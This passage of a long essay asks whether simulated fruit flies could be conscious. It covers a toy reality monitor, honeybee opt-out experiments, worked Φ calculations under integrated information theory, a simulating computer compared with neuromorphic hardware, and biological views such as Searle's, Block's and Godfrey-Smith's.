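P(flower) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x − 1) / 2s²))

If the probability is above 0.9, the monitor labels the reading "real". The steering module now acts only on readings with that label.

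| Cause of the reading | Reading x | Noise s | Replay | Forager without monitor | Monitor's output | Forager with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower, steady sensor | 0.9 | 0.3 | Off | Flies upwind | Real (probability 0.99) | Flies upwind |
| Noise, unsteady sensor | 0.9 | 1.5 | Off | Flies upwind | Noise (probability 0.54) | Hovers and samples again |
| Memory, steady sensor | 0.9 | 0.3 | On | Flies upwind | Own memory | Keeps searching |

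The odour signal is 0.9 in every row. Without the monitor, the forager has only first-order states, so it is not conscious according to any of the three versions. With the monitor, the smell of the real flower, but not the burst of noise, becomes a candidate for a conscious smell according to Lau's theory.

If the noise level s were fixed, the probability would depend only on the reading, and "real" would just mean "above a higher threshold", which is still a rule about smells. Because s changes, the monitor's output also depends on the state of the forager's own sensor and memory, which is the best reason to call it higher-order. But the program does not meet Rosenthal's condition, because the label applies to a signal and nothing represents the forager as the one smelling. To meet the condition, the programmer would have to add a model of the forager and a way to produce thoughts about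 what the forager is sensing.

Even if the wiring in the fly model of Shiu and colleagues contains a reality monitor, it would have almost nothing to do. The model's neurons are silent without input, so every spike in a sensory neuron comes from the experimenter's stimulus. Adding spontaneous firing would give a monitor two kinds of sensory spikes to tell apart. Researchers could then look for neurons whose activity depends on whether a stimulus caused the sensory spikes, with the number of spikes held equal. The model's simplified chemistry may be a more serious obstacle, because neuromodulators are a natural way to signal how reliable a circuit's input is. Reducing the neurons to point neurons would remove a monitor that relied on neuromodulators, although a programmer could restore its function by adding a simple reliability signal.

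### Honeybees that avoid hard choices

Most of the evidence that insects monitor themselves comes from honeybees. Perry and Barron (2013), in *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, let free-flying bees choose between two targets, one above a black bar and one below it. In the version Perry described in The Conversation's *What bees don't know can help them*, the upper target held sugar solution and the lower one a bitter liquid. The experimenters made the choice harder by moving the targets closer to the bar. Discover's *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices* (2013) also describes impossible trials, in which both targets were level with the bar and the reward followed no rule the bees could use. Bees could leave through an exit without choosing on some trials but had to choose on others.

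The bees left more often when the choice was hard, and they chose correctly more often when they were free to leave. They also transferred their use of the exit to a new task. Perry and Barron compare the bees' performance to that of primates in a similar test. Barron went further in Macquarie University's *Honey bees demonstrate decision making process to avoid difficult choices*, saying the results suggested that bees took the test only "when they were confident of getting it right".

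Fragments of Truth's *To Bee Or Not To Bee* (2013) points out that the result rests on only ten bees, some of which behaved very differently from the others, and calls the statistics marginally significant. A conference abstract, Perry and Barron's *Honey bees avoiding decisions* (2012), which may describe an earlier stage of the work, shows how selective such a sample can be. Of 33 trained bees, 23 learned the above-or-below rule. Ten of those learned to use the exit and kept returning, and four of the ten transferred it to the new task. As a group, these four left more often on hard trials, did better when the exit was open, and took longer to leave when the trial was hard. Results from four bees are enough to suggest that some bees can do this, but they are weak evidence about bees in general.

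The simpler explanation is that the bees learned an association. Bees that land when the targets are close to the bar get a bitter drink more often, so they may learn to leave when they see targets close to the bar, just as they learn to avoid an unrewarding flower. A bee could follow that rule without representing her own uncertainty. Perry accepts that this might explain the results but doubts that it is simpler, because the bee's brain would still have to tell hard displays from easy ones and weigh them differently, and computing uncertainty might be no harder.

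Even if a bee scored better on hard trials when it could decline some of them, that would not show that it has higher-order representations. Suppose the bee's brain holds one noisy signal about which target is higher, with an average of 2 on easy trials and 0.5 on hard ones, and a standard deviation of 1. Positive values favour the correct target. If the bee must choose, it follows the sign of the signal and is right on 98% of easy trials and 69% of hard ones. If it can leave, and does so whenever the signal is within 0.5 of zero, it leaves on 6% of easy trials and 34% of hard ones, and is right on 76% of the hard trials it takes. This hypothetical bee shows the main pattern that Perry and Barron report, using two cut-offs on a single first-order signal.

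Real bees' decisions track the quality of their evidence. In *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023) trained 20 bees on five colours that offered sugar on between 0% and 100% of trials, then tested them with plain water so that taste could not guide their choices. When the researchers replaced blue and green with two intermediate blends, the bees made fewer correct landings and took longer to land. In the easier test, quick landings were more often correct than slow ones, as in primates. MaBouDi and colleagues then built the simplest model they could with the same abilities. In such models, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and no part of the model has to represent the bee as uncertain.

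The opt-out test may also be too easy to test higher-order representation well. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, lists dolphins, rats, rhesus monkeys and honeybees among the animals that have shown signs of metacognition (awareness of one's own knowledge) in this test, and mentions only a few documented failures. In Watson's evolutionary simulation, each individual estimates its chance of success, multiplies it by the reward for the task, and attempts the task if the result exceeds the guaranteed reward for opting out. More accurate self-assessment evolved when the chance of success varied widely, and also when the task was hard but offered a large reward. A bee visiting flowers of uneven quality might face similar conditions. But Watson notes that the results would probably be the same if individuals estimated the size of the reward rather than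 their own chance of success, and that this would be less clearly metacognition.

Even if bees do represent how likely they are to be right, this may not satisfy higher-order theories, which require a representation of a perceptual state. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* reports an experiment in which people judged the orientation of faint patterns. The results suggest that they could know they had answered correctly without knowing that they had seen the pattern. A bee's exit could reflect the same kind of confidence. To meet the requirement of Lau's version, insects would have to distinguish sensory signals caused by the world from signals their own brains produced, and the exit test doesn't address this.

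### Infants and most other animals

The best-known objection to higher-order theories is that they imply that babies and dogs feel no pain. If pain is conscious only when one thinks "I am in pain", a newborn presumably does not feel it, since she has no concept of pain and perhaps none of herself. The same goes for a dog. Most people are more confident that babies and dogs feel pain than they are of any theory of consciousness, so many philosophers count this as a reason to reject higher-order theories.

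Some higher-order theorists have accepted the conclusion, at least about animals, as Peter Carruthers did before he turned to workspace theory. On this view, the simulated fly is unconscious at every level of detail, because the living fly is too. Carruthers could argue that first-order states can explain why an injured animal cries out and pulls away, and that blindsight shows that perception can guide behaviour without experience. But people with blindsight rarely act on what they cannot consciously see unless someone prompts them to guess, whereas babies and dogs respond to injury without prompting.

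Rosenthal replies that the concepts can be very simple. An animal might count as thinking about itself if it can distinguish itself from everything else, and its concept of pain need not resemble an adult's. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro defends a similar view and argues that many animals have such thoughts. But it is hard to say how simple a concept can be before it stops being one. A fly that does not mistake the motion caused by its own turning for a moving object already distinguishes itself from its surroundings in some sense, and a programmer could give a simulated fly the same ability with a single correction signal. If that were enough for a concept of self, Rosenthal's version would be much less demanding than it appears.

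Lau's version avoids the problem about concepts because a reality monitor can work in an animal that has none. Babies might have a monitor before they can think about their own minds, and dogs, rats and perhaps bees might have one too. This makes the theory more plausible for infants but harder to confine to living animals. Albantakis (2025) notes in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that a few connected neurons can often implement the mechanisms that theories of consciousness propose. The forager above has a monitor of roughly the right kind, and its output guides action. Lau would have to treat the forager as a candidate for consciousness or add a further condition, unless a steering module that responds to the label "real" doesn't count as forming beliefs.

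## Why integrated information theory gives digital simulations almost no consciousness

A programmer can write a workspace or a reality monitor, so if either is what makes an animal conscious, a program that contains it is a candidate for consciousness on any machine that really runs it. Under integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since the early 2000s, the machine matters, because consciousness depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another. A simulated fly exists only as numbers that the computer's circuits store and change, so to judge whether it is conscious we have to look at those circuits. Chandaria and colleagues call IIT's critical level "intrinsic causal structure" and place it one level below computation.

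Tononi and his colleagues start from experience rather than from the brain. They hold that every experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, is a unified whole, has definite borders and has an inner structure. For example, someone who wakes up facing a white wall sees the wall, the bed and her own body in a single view, not in separate experiences of the left and right halves of the room. They argue that the physical system behind an experience must have matching properties. By "physical" they mean only the power to affect things and be affected by them. The system must have this power over itself, in a specific way, and as one whole. IIT identifies the experience with the structure of that causal power, so what the system is made of and what it does are irrelevant.

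### Φ for a system of two units

IIT measures consciousness by integrated information, written Φ, which is how far a system's cause-and-effect structure exceeds that of its parts. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current way of calculating it. Two units, A and B, are enough to show how it works. Each is either on or off. At every step, A copies what B was doing a moment earlier and gets it right 90% of the time, while B copies A and gets it right 80% of the time. The transition table gives the probability of each next state:

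| State now | Next: both off | Next: only A on | Next: only B on | Next: both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Only A on | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Only B on | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Both on | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

To fill in such a table for a real system, an experimenter would have to put the system into each state and record what follows. Watching it run is not enough, because two units can switch on and off together without either affecting the other.

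Suppose only A is on. The most likely next state is the one with only B on, which has a probability of 0.72. If we knew nothing about the present and treated all four states as equally likely, that probability would be 0.25, the average of its column. The intrinsic information that the present state carries about this effect is

ii = p × log₂(p / p₀) = 0.72 × log₂(0.72 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10 ibits

Information in ibits, or intrinsic bits, is the information in ordinary bits about one particular state, multiplied by the probability of that state. A unit that determines its own next state with certainty carries 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 ibit. If we add a unit that behaves like a fair coin, the pair carries only 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5 ibits, although it still carries 1 ordinary bit. A system therefore loses ibits by taking in parts that it can't control, which limits how far a conscious system can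 extend.

The same calculation works backwards in time. The most likely previous state has only B on, again with a probability of 0.72 and 1.10 ibits.

To test whether the pair is one system or two, we cut a connection by replacing its signal with random noise and see how much less likely the effect becomes. If we cut the connection from A to B, B's next state is equally likely to be either of its two states, so the probability of the effect falls from 0.72 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The loss is 0.72 × log₂(0.72 / 0.45) ≈ 0.49 ibits. Cutting the connection from B to A loses 0.61 ibits, and cutting both loses 1.10, or 0.55 per connection. The theory uses the cut with the smallest loss per connection, which here is the cut from A to B. The same calculation for causes also gives 0.49, and if the two results differed, the theory would use the smaller. The pair's system integrated information, φₛ, is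 therefore 0.49 ibits.

If A had no effect on B, cutting the connection from A to B would change nothing, and φₛ would be zero. φₛ is also zero for any larger system unless every unit can influence every other, directly or through other units. A network whose signals travel in only one direction therefore always has a φₛ of zero, however sophisticated its output.

φₛ settles whether a set of units is one system. The quantity of consciousness, Φ, comes from a second stage, which examines every subset of the units. Unit A, by being on, makes it likelier that B was on a moment ago and that B will be on next. IIT calls this a distinction, and it is worth about 0.54 ibits. Unit B, by being off, specifies another of the same size. The two together add no third distinction, because their joint effect is no more than their separate effects combined. Distinctions that concern the same units in the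 same states are bound by relations, which have values of their own, and Φ is the sum of all these values. A system of four units can have up to 15 distinctions, one for each subset, and relations can link many combinations of them, so Φ rises steeply with rich wiring. Chandaria and colleagues reproduce two networks of six units each. The one whose signals run mostly forward has a Φ of 0.48 ibits, while a lattice with many loops has 11,452.

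B contributes to the pair's experience by being off, because it could have been on and that would have made a difference. In IIT, a silent neuron can matter as much as a firing one. The silence of Shiu and colleagues' fly model seemed to be an obstacle to ignition and reality monitoring, but it is not an obstacle to consciousness under IIT. According to IIT, the simulated fly has almost no consciousness because of the computer that runs it.

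### How the maximum fixes the borders and the grain

Many overlapping sets of units may have a φₛ above zero, but under IIT's exclusion rule only the one with the highest φₛ counts. In one example from Albantakis and colleagues, three units together have a φₛ of 0.13, two of them without the third have 0.17, and one of those two alone has 0.06. The pair is a complex, meaning a set of units that is more integrated than any set overlapping it. Only complexes are conscious, so the trio and the single unit have no experience of their own. To find further complexes, the search is repeated among the units outside the first. The exclusion rule reflects the claim that every experience has definite borders, and it prevents the same causal power from being counted twice.

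The same rule determines what the units are. An observer could describe a fly's brain as a few dozen regions, as neurons, as synapses or as molecules, and could follow it in steps of a millisecond or a second. Under IIT, the description with the highest φₛ gives the system's real units.

Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016), in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, found that a system can have more causal power over itself when described in larger units. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) distinguishes two ways this happens. Coarse-graining treats a group of small units as one large unit whose state summarises theirs. If the small units are noisy, their total can be much more predictable than any one of them, so the system determines its next state more precisely. Black-boxing hides the inner workings of a group and keeps only its output. This can raise integration because weak links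 inside the box no longer count as places where the system can be cut. A neuron is a natural candidate for black-boxing because its thousands of ion channels together produce a single output, the spike.

*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for such larger units, called macro units. A macro unit consists of a set of small units, a number of small time steps, and a rule that turns the history of those units over those steps into one of two states. It can have only two states because a unit with more would need internal machinery to tell them apart, and the calculation would wrongly credit that machinery to the larger scale. A macro unit must also have a φₛ that is above zero and higher than that of any smaller system inside it, a condition the paper calls "maximally irreducible within".

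An example with four units in a square illustrates the condition. Each unit strongly affects its neighbour to the side. With no vertical connections, a vertical pair has a φₛ of zero, so it cannot be a macro unit. With very weak vertical connections, the pair's φₛ rises to 0.005, but it still fails because each unit alone has 0.024. The pair qualifies only when the vertical connections are strong. Without this condition, an observer could group nearly unrelated units into whatever pattern gave a high score, and the theory would count the result as conscious.

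Under IIT, the right level of detail is a fact about the physical system, whereas under other theories the programmer chooses a level of detail and the question is whether it is enough. If a living fly's φₛ peaks with whole neurons as units, ion channels matter only through their effects on neurons. If it peaks with synapses or something smaller, reproducing the fly's experience requires reproducing its causal structure at that finer grain. In either case the copy must physically have that structure, and a description of it in a computer's memory is not enough.

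### A four-unit network and the computer that simulates it

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) applies these rules to simulations small enough to calculate. It uses pairs of systems built from simple on-or-off units, where one system in each pair is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other exactly.

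The best-known example compares PQRS, a network of four logic gates wired in loops, with a computer made of 117 units. Given the same starting state, the two produce the same outputs for as long as they run. PQRS is a single complex with a Φ of 391.25 ibits. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) reports that the computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero. Some of its parts, such as the memory registers and the clock, have a φₛ above zero and form tiny complexes, but their structures have nothing in common with that of PQRS. Chandaria and colleagues give the computer's Φ as under 6 ibits, which must come from these parts because the φₛ of the whole is zero.

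The difference comes from the wiring. In PQRS, the gate P acts directly on the gates it connects to, but in the computer, the bit that stands for P doesn't act directly on the bit that stands for Q. Instead, circuits read P's bit, look up the stored rule for Q and write the result into Q's register, then do the same for the next unit. A program can therefore contain a loop between P and Q even when the hardware has no such loop. A clock can also be enough to make φₛ zero for the entire machine. If the clock drives all the other circuits and none of them acts back on it, cutting the connections into the clock makes no difference, so φₛ is zero.

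Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. This holds for any function because a stored-program computer keeps the rules of the simulated system in memory. For example, a network of four on-or-off units has 16 states, so a table of what each unit does next in each state has 64 entries. There are 2⁶⁴ such tables (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), each describing a different network. A computer that can store one table can store any of them, and it switches from simulating one network to another by loading new entries, without changing its wiring. According to *Only what exists can cause*, the computer's small complexes would be the same whichever system it was simulating.

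Findlay and colleagues have shown what IIT implies about computers, but this is no evidence that IIT is true. A computational functionalist can also question how equivalent PQRS and the computer are. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the two match only in their input and output. They reach their outputs by different steps, so a functionalist who thinks those steps matter need not hold that they have the same experience. A simulation that copies the internal organisation of a brain would test that kind of functionalism more fairly. IIT would still imply the same thing about such a simulation, because the brain's organisation would be in the program and the hardware would still have its own.

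Systems that perform the same function can differ in Φ even when none of them is a computer. Albantakis and colleagues found this when they compared three networks of three units each.

### The fly at every step of model detail

A conventional processor can run a simulated fly at any of the five steps of detail, from behaviour alone down to molecules. Each step needs more memory and processing, but the circuits are the same. According to IIT, the computer therefore forms many tiny complexes at every step, none of which resembles a fly.

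Tononi and Christof Koch drew this conclusion for a much larger brain in *Consciousness* (2014), where they consider a computer simulating the human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They compare it to a computer that simulates a giant star but does not bend space-time around itself as the star would. The physical computer is as real as a brain, but they suspect it would break up into many small complexes, each existing at the very fast pace of the computer's clock.

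According to IIT, the computer's registers would have some minimal experience, if a φₛ above zero in so small a part amounts to anything we would recognise as experience. But they would have it whether the computer was simulating a fly or running a spreadsheet. A data centre simulating a billion flies would therefore contain about as much consciousness as the same data centre forecasting the weather, and adding more flies or simulating them in more detail would not increase it.

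On IIT, unlike the workspace and higher-order theories, a living fly could be richly conscious and its perfect digital copy would still not be.

### Neuromorphic hardware and living flies

*What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a paper on IIT, accepts that a silicon-based brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are. A machine could meet this condition if each neuron were a physical circuit and each connection a physical link through which one circuit acts on another. The machine would then physically contain the loops of the fly's wiring, and IIT's calculation could detect them.

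Chips sold as neuromorphic meet the condition to very different degrees, and the machines that have run the fly model are mostly poor candidates.

| System | Where a neuron's state is | How one neuron affects another | What IIT probably implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional processor | An entry in shared memory | The processor reads one entry and rewrites others | Tiny complexes unrelated to the fly |
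| Ye's FPGA | 24 bits in the chip's memory | Shared update circuits, in turn | Tiny complexes unrelated to the fly |
| Loihi 2 | An entry in one core's memory | Messages between cores | Mostly fragments, but nobody has calculated it |
| Analogue neuromorphic chip | A circuit of its own | Signals between circuits | Open, and the best chance of a large complex |
| Living fly | The cell itself | Synapses and gap junctions | Probably one or more sizeable complexes |

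On Ye's chip, each update circuit serves nearly 4,000 neurons. Loihi 2 is closer to a brain because its cores work in parallel, but within each core, neurons are still stored as numbers in memory. Even on an analogue chip, if the spikes travelled over shared digital links, those links could be weak points that divide the system into separate parts.

Theorists have not calculated Φ for any of these machines. *Only what exists can cause* explicitly excludes quantum computers and fully neuromorphic computers from its claim that simulations aren't conscious. Chandaria and colleagues say only that a high Φ would seem to require more neuromorphic, recurrent and parallel designs.

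Model detail matters again on neuromorphic hardware, because the physical circuits have to match the animal at the scale of its intrinsic units. A chip with one circuit per point neuron would copy a fly well if those units turned out to be whole neurons and the chip's connections were correct. The known wiring errors in Shiu and colleagues' model would give a physical copy a different causal structure from the fly's, and so, according to IIT, a different experience or several smaller ones. The missing gap junctions are especially important because many of them pass signals both ways and so could add to integration.

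Living flies may have high integrated information because their neurons act on one another directly and their brains contain many loops, which matter more than size. The cerebellum is heavily connected to the cortex but appears not to matter for human consciousness, which Tononi has explained by the scarcity of connections between its neighbouring modules. A fly's brain with dense loops could in principle have a larger complex than a much bigger structure made of separate modules. The complex would probably not include the whole brain, and it would exclude any neurons that only receive signals from it or only send signals to it.

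Nobody can check this by exact calculation. If we treat each of the model's 127,400 neurons as simply on or off, the transition table needs a row for each of about 10³⁸³⁵¹ states. Even the worm's 302 neurons would need about 8 × 10⁹⁰ rows, so researchers who apply the measure to recordings from living flies work with a few channels at a time. The worm fares better under IIT than under workspace theory because IIT requires only a complex, which two units can form.

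### From 117 units to a real processor

Findlay and colleagues analysed an idealised computer of 117 logic gates. A laptop has billions of transistors, several cores, and electrical effects between neighbouring components that no wiring diagram shows. The claim that a laptop simulating a fly would also break into fragments is an extrapolation, and its proponents state it tentatively. Tononi and Koch "suspect" it, and *What we are is more than what we do* calls it likely.

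Tononi and Koch base their suspicion on the small number of inputs and outputs of each component in digital circuits. A logic gate usually has a handful of inputs, while some of the fly's neurons have thousands. But sparse connections alone do not guarantee that a system breaks into fragments. In a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about an earlier version of Φ, Tononi accepted that a large grid of simple gates could score very high. A processor's sparse links, one-way signals and shared circuits together work against a high φₛ, but nobody has shown that this combination always keeps φₛ low in a chip with billions of parts.

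If some part of a modern processor turned out to be a large complex, it would be conscious according to integrated information theory, and it would be wrong to say that digital computers have almost no consciousness. But the complex's structure would come mainly from the chip's wiring, so it would also be there when the chip ran other programs. The states of its units would vary with the program, and its experience might vary with them, but there is no reason to expect a program that simulates a fly to give it experiences like a fly's. The conclusion that a simulated fly does not have a fly's experiences is therefore safer than the conclusion that the computer has hardly any experience.

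### Whether a coarser description recovers the simulated network

IIT's rules about grain suggest a way that the simulation might have more consciousness. If we track only the four bits of the 117-unit computer that stand for P, Q, R and S, and look at them once per full cycle of the program, after the computer has updated all four, they follow PQRS's transition table exactly. If IIT accepted this grain, the computer would be a system of four macro units with a Φ of 391.25 ibits, and by the same reasoning a laptop might contain the causal structure of a fly's brain.

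The rules that Marshall and colleagues published in 2026 block this. Between one cycle and the next, P affects Q only through the computer's other circuits. IIT allows circuits to carry effects between macro units, but each circuit can do this for only one macro unit, so that its causal power isn't counted several times. In a stored-program computer, the same circuits carry the effects of all four bits. If we assign them to P, the calculation replaces the signals they receive from Q, R and S with noise, and most of PQRS's structure disappears. Putting the shared circuits inside one large macro unit doesn't help, because a macro unit must be integrated and the computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero.

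The case against simulated flies therefore depends heavily on a technical rule about shared circuits. The rule has a purpose of its own, although a sceptic may wonder whether the verdict on computers shaped it, since Tononi's group had reached that verdict long before publishing the rule. Marshall and colleagues explain that without the rule, the calculation would attribute to macro units causal links that belong to the machinery around them, and so overestimate how integrated systems are. They add that earlier versions prevented arbitrary groupings in a clumsier way, by cutting systems apart at the smallest scale even when the units were meant to be large.

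Suppose 127,400 small processors each simulated one neuron and were wired to one another as the fly's neurons are. No circuit would serve two neurons, so the rule on sharing would not exclude a coarse description that matches the fly. That description would still need a higher φₛ than all the others, and nobody has calculated those values. If it had one, then according to IIT a digital machine could have a fly's experience without any analogue circuits, as long as its neurons did not take turns using the same circuits.

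### Cerullo's case against exclusion

*The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo 2015) criticizes two principles with similar names, mainly "information exclusion", the idea that an experience is rich because of everything it rules out. Tononi had compared a photodiode with a person looking into a dark room. According to him, the person is much more conscious because she rules out every other scene she could have seen, while the photodiode rules out only light. Cerullo doesn't share this intuition and objects that Tononi gives no argument for it. The 2022 version of IIT drops this wording from its axioms and says only that each experience is specific. But its formula for intrinsic information still reflects the idea, because it compares a state's probability with what it would be if all states were equally likely.

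The other objection is to the exclusion rule, which lets only the maximum be conscious. Cerullo borrows a case from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. If a tiny conscious organism became part of your brain, the two together could form a larger conscious entity that took priority over the brain alone, and you would immediately lose consciousness. Cerullo adds that the rule cannot be tested, since we could never know whether we were part of another conscious being.

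Schwitzgebel's case is weaker than it sounds, because the rule selects the most integrated set of units, not the largest. Adding an organism only loosely connected to the brain would normally lower φₛ, as adding the third unit did in the example where the pair scored 0.17 and the trio 0.13, so the brain alone would remain the complex. If adding the organism raised φₛ slightly, say from 10 to 10.1 in invented numbers, the larger set would become the complex, but its causal structure would be nearly the same, so its experience should be too. The case still has some force, because a tiny change in wiring would decide which of two entities exists, and nothing in our experience seems to reveal such a threshold.

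IIT's conclusion about simulated flies depends only partly on exclusion. According to IIT, the 117-unit computer as a whole is not conscious because its φₛ is zero, which would be true even if overlapping systems could all be conscious at once. Exclusion matters more for the choice of grain. Without it, the description of the computer as four macro units would count if it satisfied the rules for macro units, even if another description had a higher φₛ. Someone who rejects exclusion but accepts the rest of IIT should therefore be less confident that a simulated fly is unconscious.

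Cerullo also tries to show that the evidence for IIT is weak by inventing a deliberately trivial rival, "Circular Coordinated Message Theory", in which consciousness is information travelling in feedback loops. Like IIT, it implies that cutting the connection between the two halves of the brain produces two conscious systems and that the cerebellum is not conscious, which are two of the findings Tononi cites in support of IIT. The rival theory could easily be applied to the loops in a program, so evidence that fits both theories does not help to show that consciousness depends on the hardware.

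### Replacing neurons one at a time

Cerullo and Murray Shanahan both object to what IIT implies about functionalism. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Shanahan, a computer scientist, notes that IIT makes functionalism about consciousness false, and he tests this consequence with versions of an older thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts that respond in exactly the same way. Her behaviour never changes, and she insists throughout that she feels fine. If she ends up unconscious, she must have lost consciousness either suddenly at some particular neuron, which seems arbitrary, or gradually without ever mentioning it.

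If each neuron is replaced by a physical device that acts directly on its neighbours as the old cell did, the causal structure can stay much the same, and IIT predicts that consciousness does not fade. Cerullo avoids this result by having the replacements send their signals by radio to one conventional computer, which does the computing for all of them and sends the results back. IIT then implies that consciousness shrinks as the computer takes over the work of more neurons.

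Defenders of IIT accept that moving the work of a person's neurons to a computer could shrink her experience without changing what she says. In their view, experience depends on what a system is, and speech is something a system does. Each neuron whose work moves to the computer drops out of the person's complex, so her experience becomes smaller. She might not notice the loss, because noticing it would require an experience with the right structure, which the remaining complex may not have. This answer is consistent, but Shanahan points to a problem it creates for self-knowledge. IIT starts from the certainty each of us has that we are conscious. After the replacement, the patient would express the same certainty in the same words, and she would be wrong. Tononi and his colleagues can reply that her words no longer express any certainty, because no one is there to be certain. But then people's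 reports of their experience, which researchers rely on in nearly every study of consciousness, are less closely connected to that experience than those studies assume. The related unfolding argument uses this gap to argue that IIT is untestable.

The thought experiment is less troubling for a fly. Flies give no reports, so a fly could not contradict itself if a computer replaced its neurons one at a time while it went on feeding and grooming. The remaining worry is that consciousness could disappear, suddenly or gradually, without any change in behaviour. Someone who finds that incredible in a person might accept it in an insect, though the causal facts IIT relies on would be the same in both.

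## Biological views: living matter, brain rhythms and metabolism

If integrated information theory is right, a chip wired like a fly's brain could have a fly's experiences, whatever the chip was made of. Biological naturalists think that consciousness depends on biological properties of living organisms or their nervous systems, but they disagree about which ones. Among philosophers, John Searle spoke in general terms of the causal powers of brains, Ned Block has suggested that the constant switching between electrical and chemical signals may matter, and Peter Godfrey-Smith points to electrical rhythms that spread through large parts of the brain. The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to the way a living body keeps itself alive. On these proposals, adding detail to a simulated fly would not be enough to make it conscious. They differ about whether a new kind of machine could be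 conscious without being alive.

### Searle's causal powers

Searle gave biological naturalism its name. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, describes the original version as the view that conscious states are higher-level properties of the brain's neurobiology and do not reduce to it. Searle compared consciousness to digestion. A stomach digests food because of its chemistry, and a program that simulates that chemistry doesn't digest anything. He argued that brains likewise cause consciousness through their biology, and that a program doesn't gain that power by simulating a brain.

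One of Searle's reasons is that what a machine computes depends on how someone interprets it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a circuit that puts out 5 volts only if both of its inputs are at 5 volts. The circuit computes AND if 5 volts stands for "true", and OR if 0 volts does. Whether an animal is in pain doesn't depend on anyone's labels, so Searle concluded that pain can't consist in running a program. Philosophers such as David Chalmers reply that a computation is a pattern of causes and effects, which a machine has however we label its states.

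Searle's argument applies equally to a program that simulates every molecule in a fly, because the added detail gives the program more symbols to manipulate but no new kind of causal power. He allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could be conscious, so nonliving hardware might be enough. Because he left it to neuroscience to identify those powers, his view rules out relying on a program alone but doesn't specify whether an engineer would need to copy a fly's synapses, membranes or metabolism. It also leaves open whether a living fly has the powers.

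### Block's alternation of electricity and chemistry

Block has a more specific suggestion, though he has made it only in brief sketches, according to *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023). He thinks it might matter to consciousness that signals between neurons keep changing from electrical to chemical and back. A spike is electrical, but at a chemical synapse it releases molecules that cross a tiny gap and change the voltage of the next cell.

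The fly model of Shiu and colleagues represents the alternation between electrical and chemical signals. When a neuron fires, the model changes the next neuron's input, g, and g then changes that neuron's voltage. The change in g represents the chemical step, which a simulation of every transmitter molecule would represent in far more detail. In both simulations, however, the computer stores voltage and chemistry as bits, and its own signals stay electrical. Point neurons would therefore be detailed enough if the alternation only had to be represented. If it has to happen physically, adding detail to the model would not help, and a conscious artificial fly would need a machine whose signals physically change form.

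It is unclear how much such a machine would have to resemble a fly. One that alternated between electric current and light would keep the switching but lose the chemistry, and Block's suggestion leaves open whether that would be enough. Gap junctions have no chemical step, so they don't contribute to the alternation he describes.

Godfrey-Smith points out that alternating between electrical and chemical signals may simply be good design. A nervous system that only spread chemicals widely, without targeted connections, would be slow. One with only direct electrical links would be fast but would have difficulty learning, because adjusting chemical synapses is a good way for experience to rewire a network. Evolution would therefore probably have produced the mixture even if it had nothing to do with consciousness. He doesn't think this refutes Block, since any feature that matters to consciousness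 must have evolved somehow, but he can't see why the alternation would help to explain experience.

### Godfrey-Smith's rhythms

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of activity in the brain. Neurons fire and send signals across synapses to specific other neurons. Slower, more diffuse electrical rhythms also spread across large areas as charged particles flow back and forth through cell membranes, often without making a neuron fire. An electroencephalogram (EEG) picks up these rhythms from outside the skull. They affect when neurons fire, and firing affects them, but he argues that they are not just the firing measured at a larger scale. He conjectures that experience depends on the combination of synaptic networks and large-scale rhythms. He adds that a conscious system must have a point of view, which animals acquire through sensing, acting and the processing that connects the two.

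Godfrey-Smith chooses rhythms partly because of what everyday experience is like. At any moment, your experience includes whatever you are attending to, but also background noise, your posture, your mood and how tired you are. He calls this whole an experiential profile. If a brain's activity is a large-scale pattern that many influences change at once, that would explain why they all affect the same experience. He admits in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026) that this idea is speculative. It also conflicts with the claim, associated with workspace theory, that we are conscious of only one thing at a time, but he finds that claim hard to believe.

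Many neuroscientists think brain rhythms are only a by-product. Neurons may oscillate because of the way cells work, and oscillating things tend to fall into step, as pendulum clocks do. The rhythms may instead help to keep the brain's activity under control without contributing to what anyone feels. The best evidence against the by-product view comes from experiments that change a rhythm directly. When researchers used an electrical device on the scalp to make a slow rhythm more synchronised, people did better on memory tests. This suggests that the rhythm affects memory, but not that it affects experience.

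### Attention and rhythms in the fly

Much of Godfrey-Smith's case rests on fruit flies. In an early experiment, published in 2003, Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's visual field while recording electrical activity in its brain. They found a fast response of 20 to 30 cycles a second (the beta range) and a slower wave. According to Godfrey-Smith, the fast response changed with reward and with the object's shape, but not with how the object and its background were lit. The slower wave changed with the lighting, but not with reward or shape. In a sleep-like state, the fast response fell sharply and the slow one did not. So the slow wave seems to have followed the light reaching the fly's eyes, while the fast response followed how important the object was to the fly.

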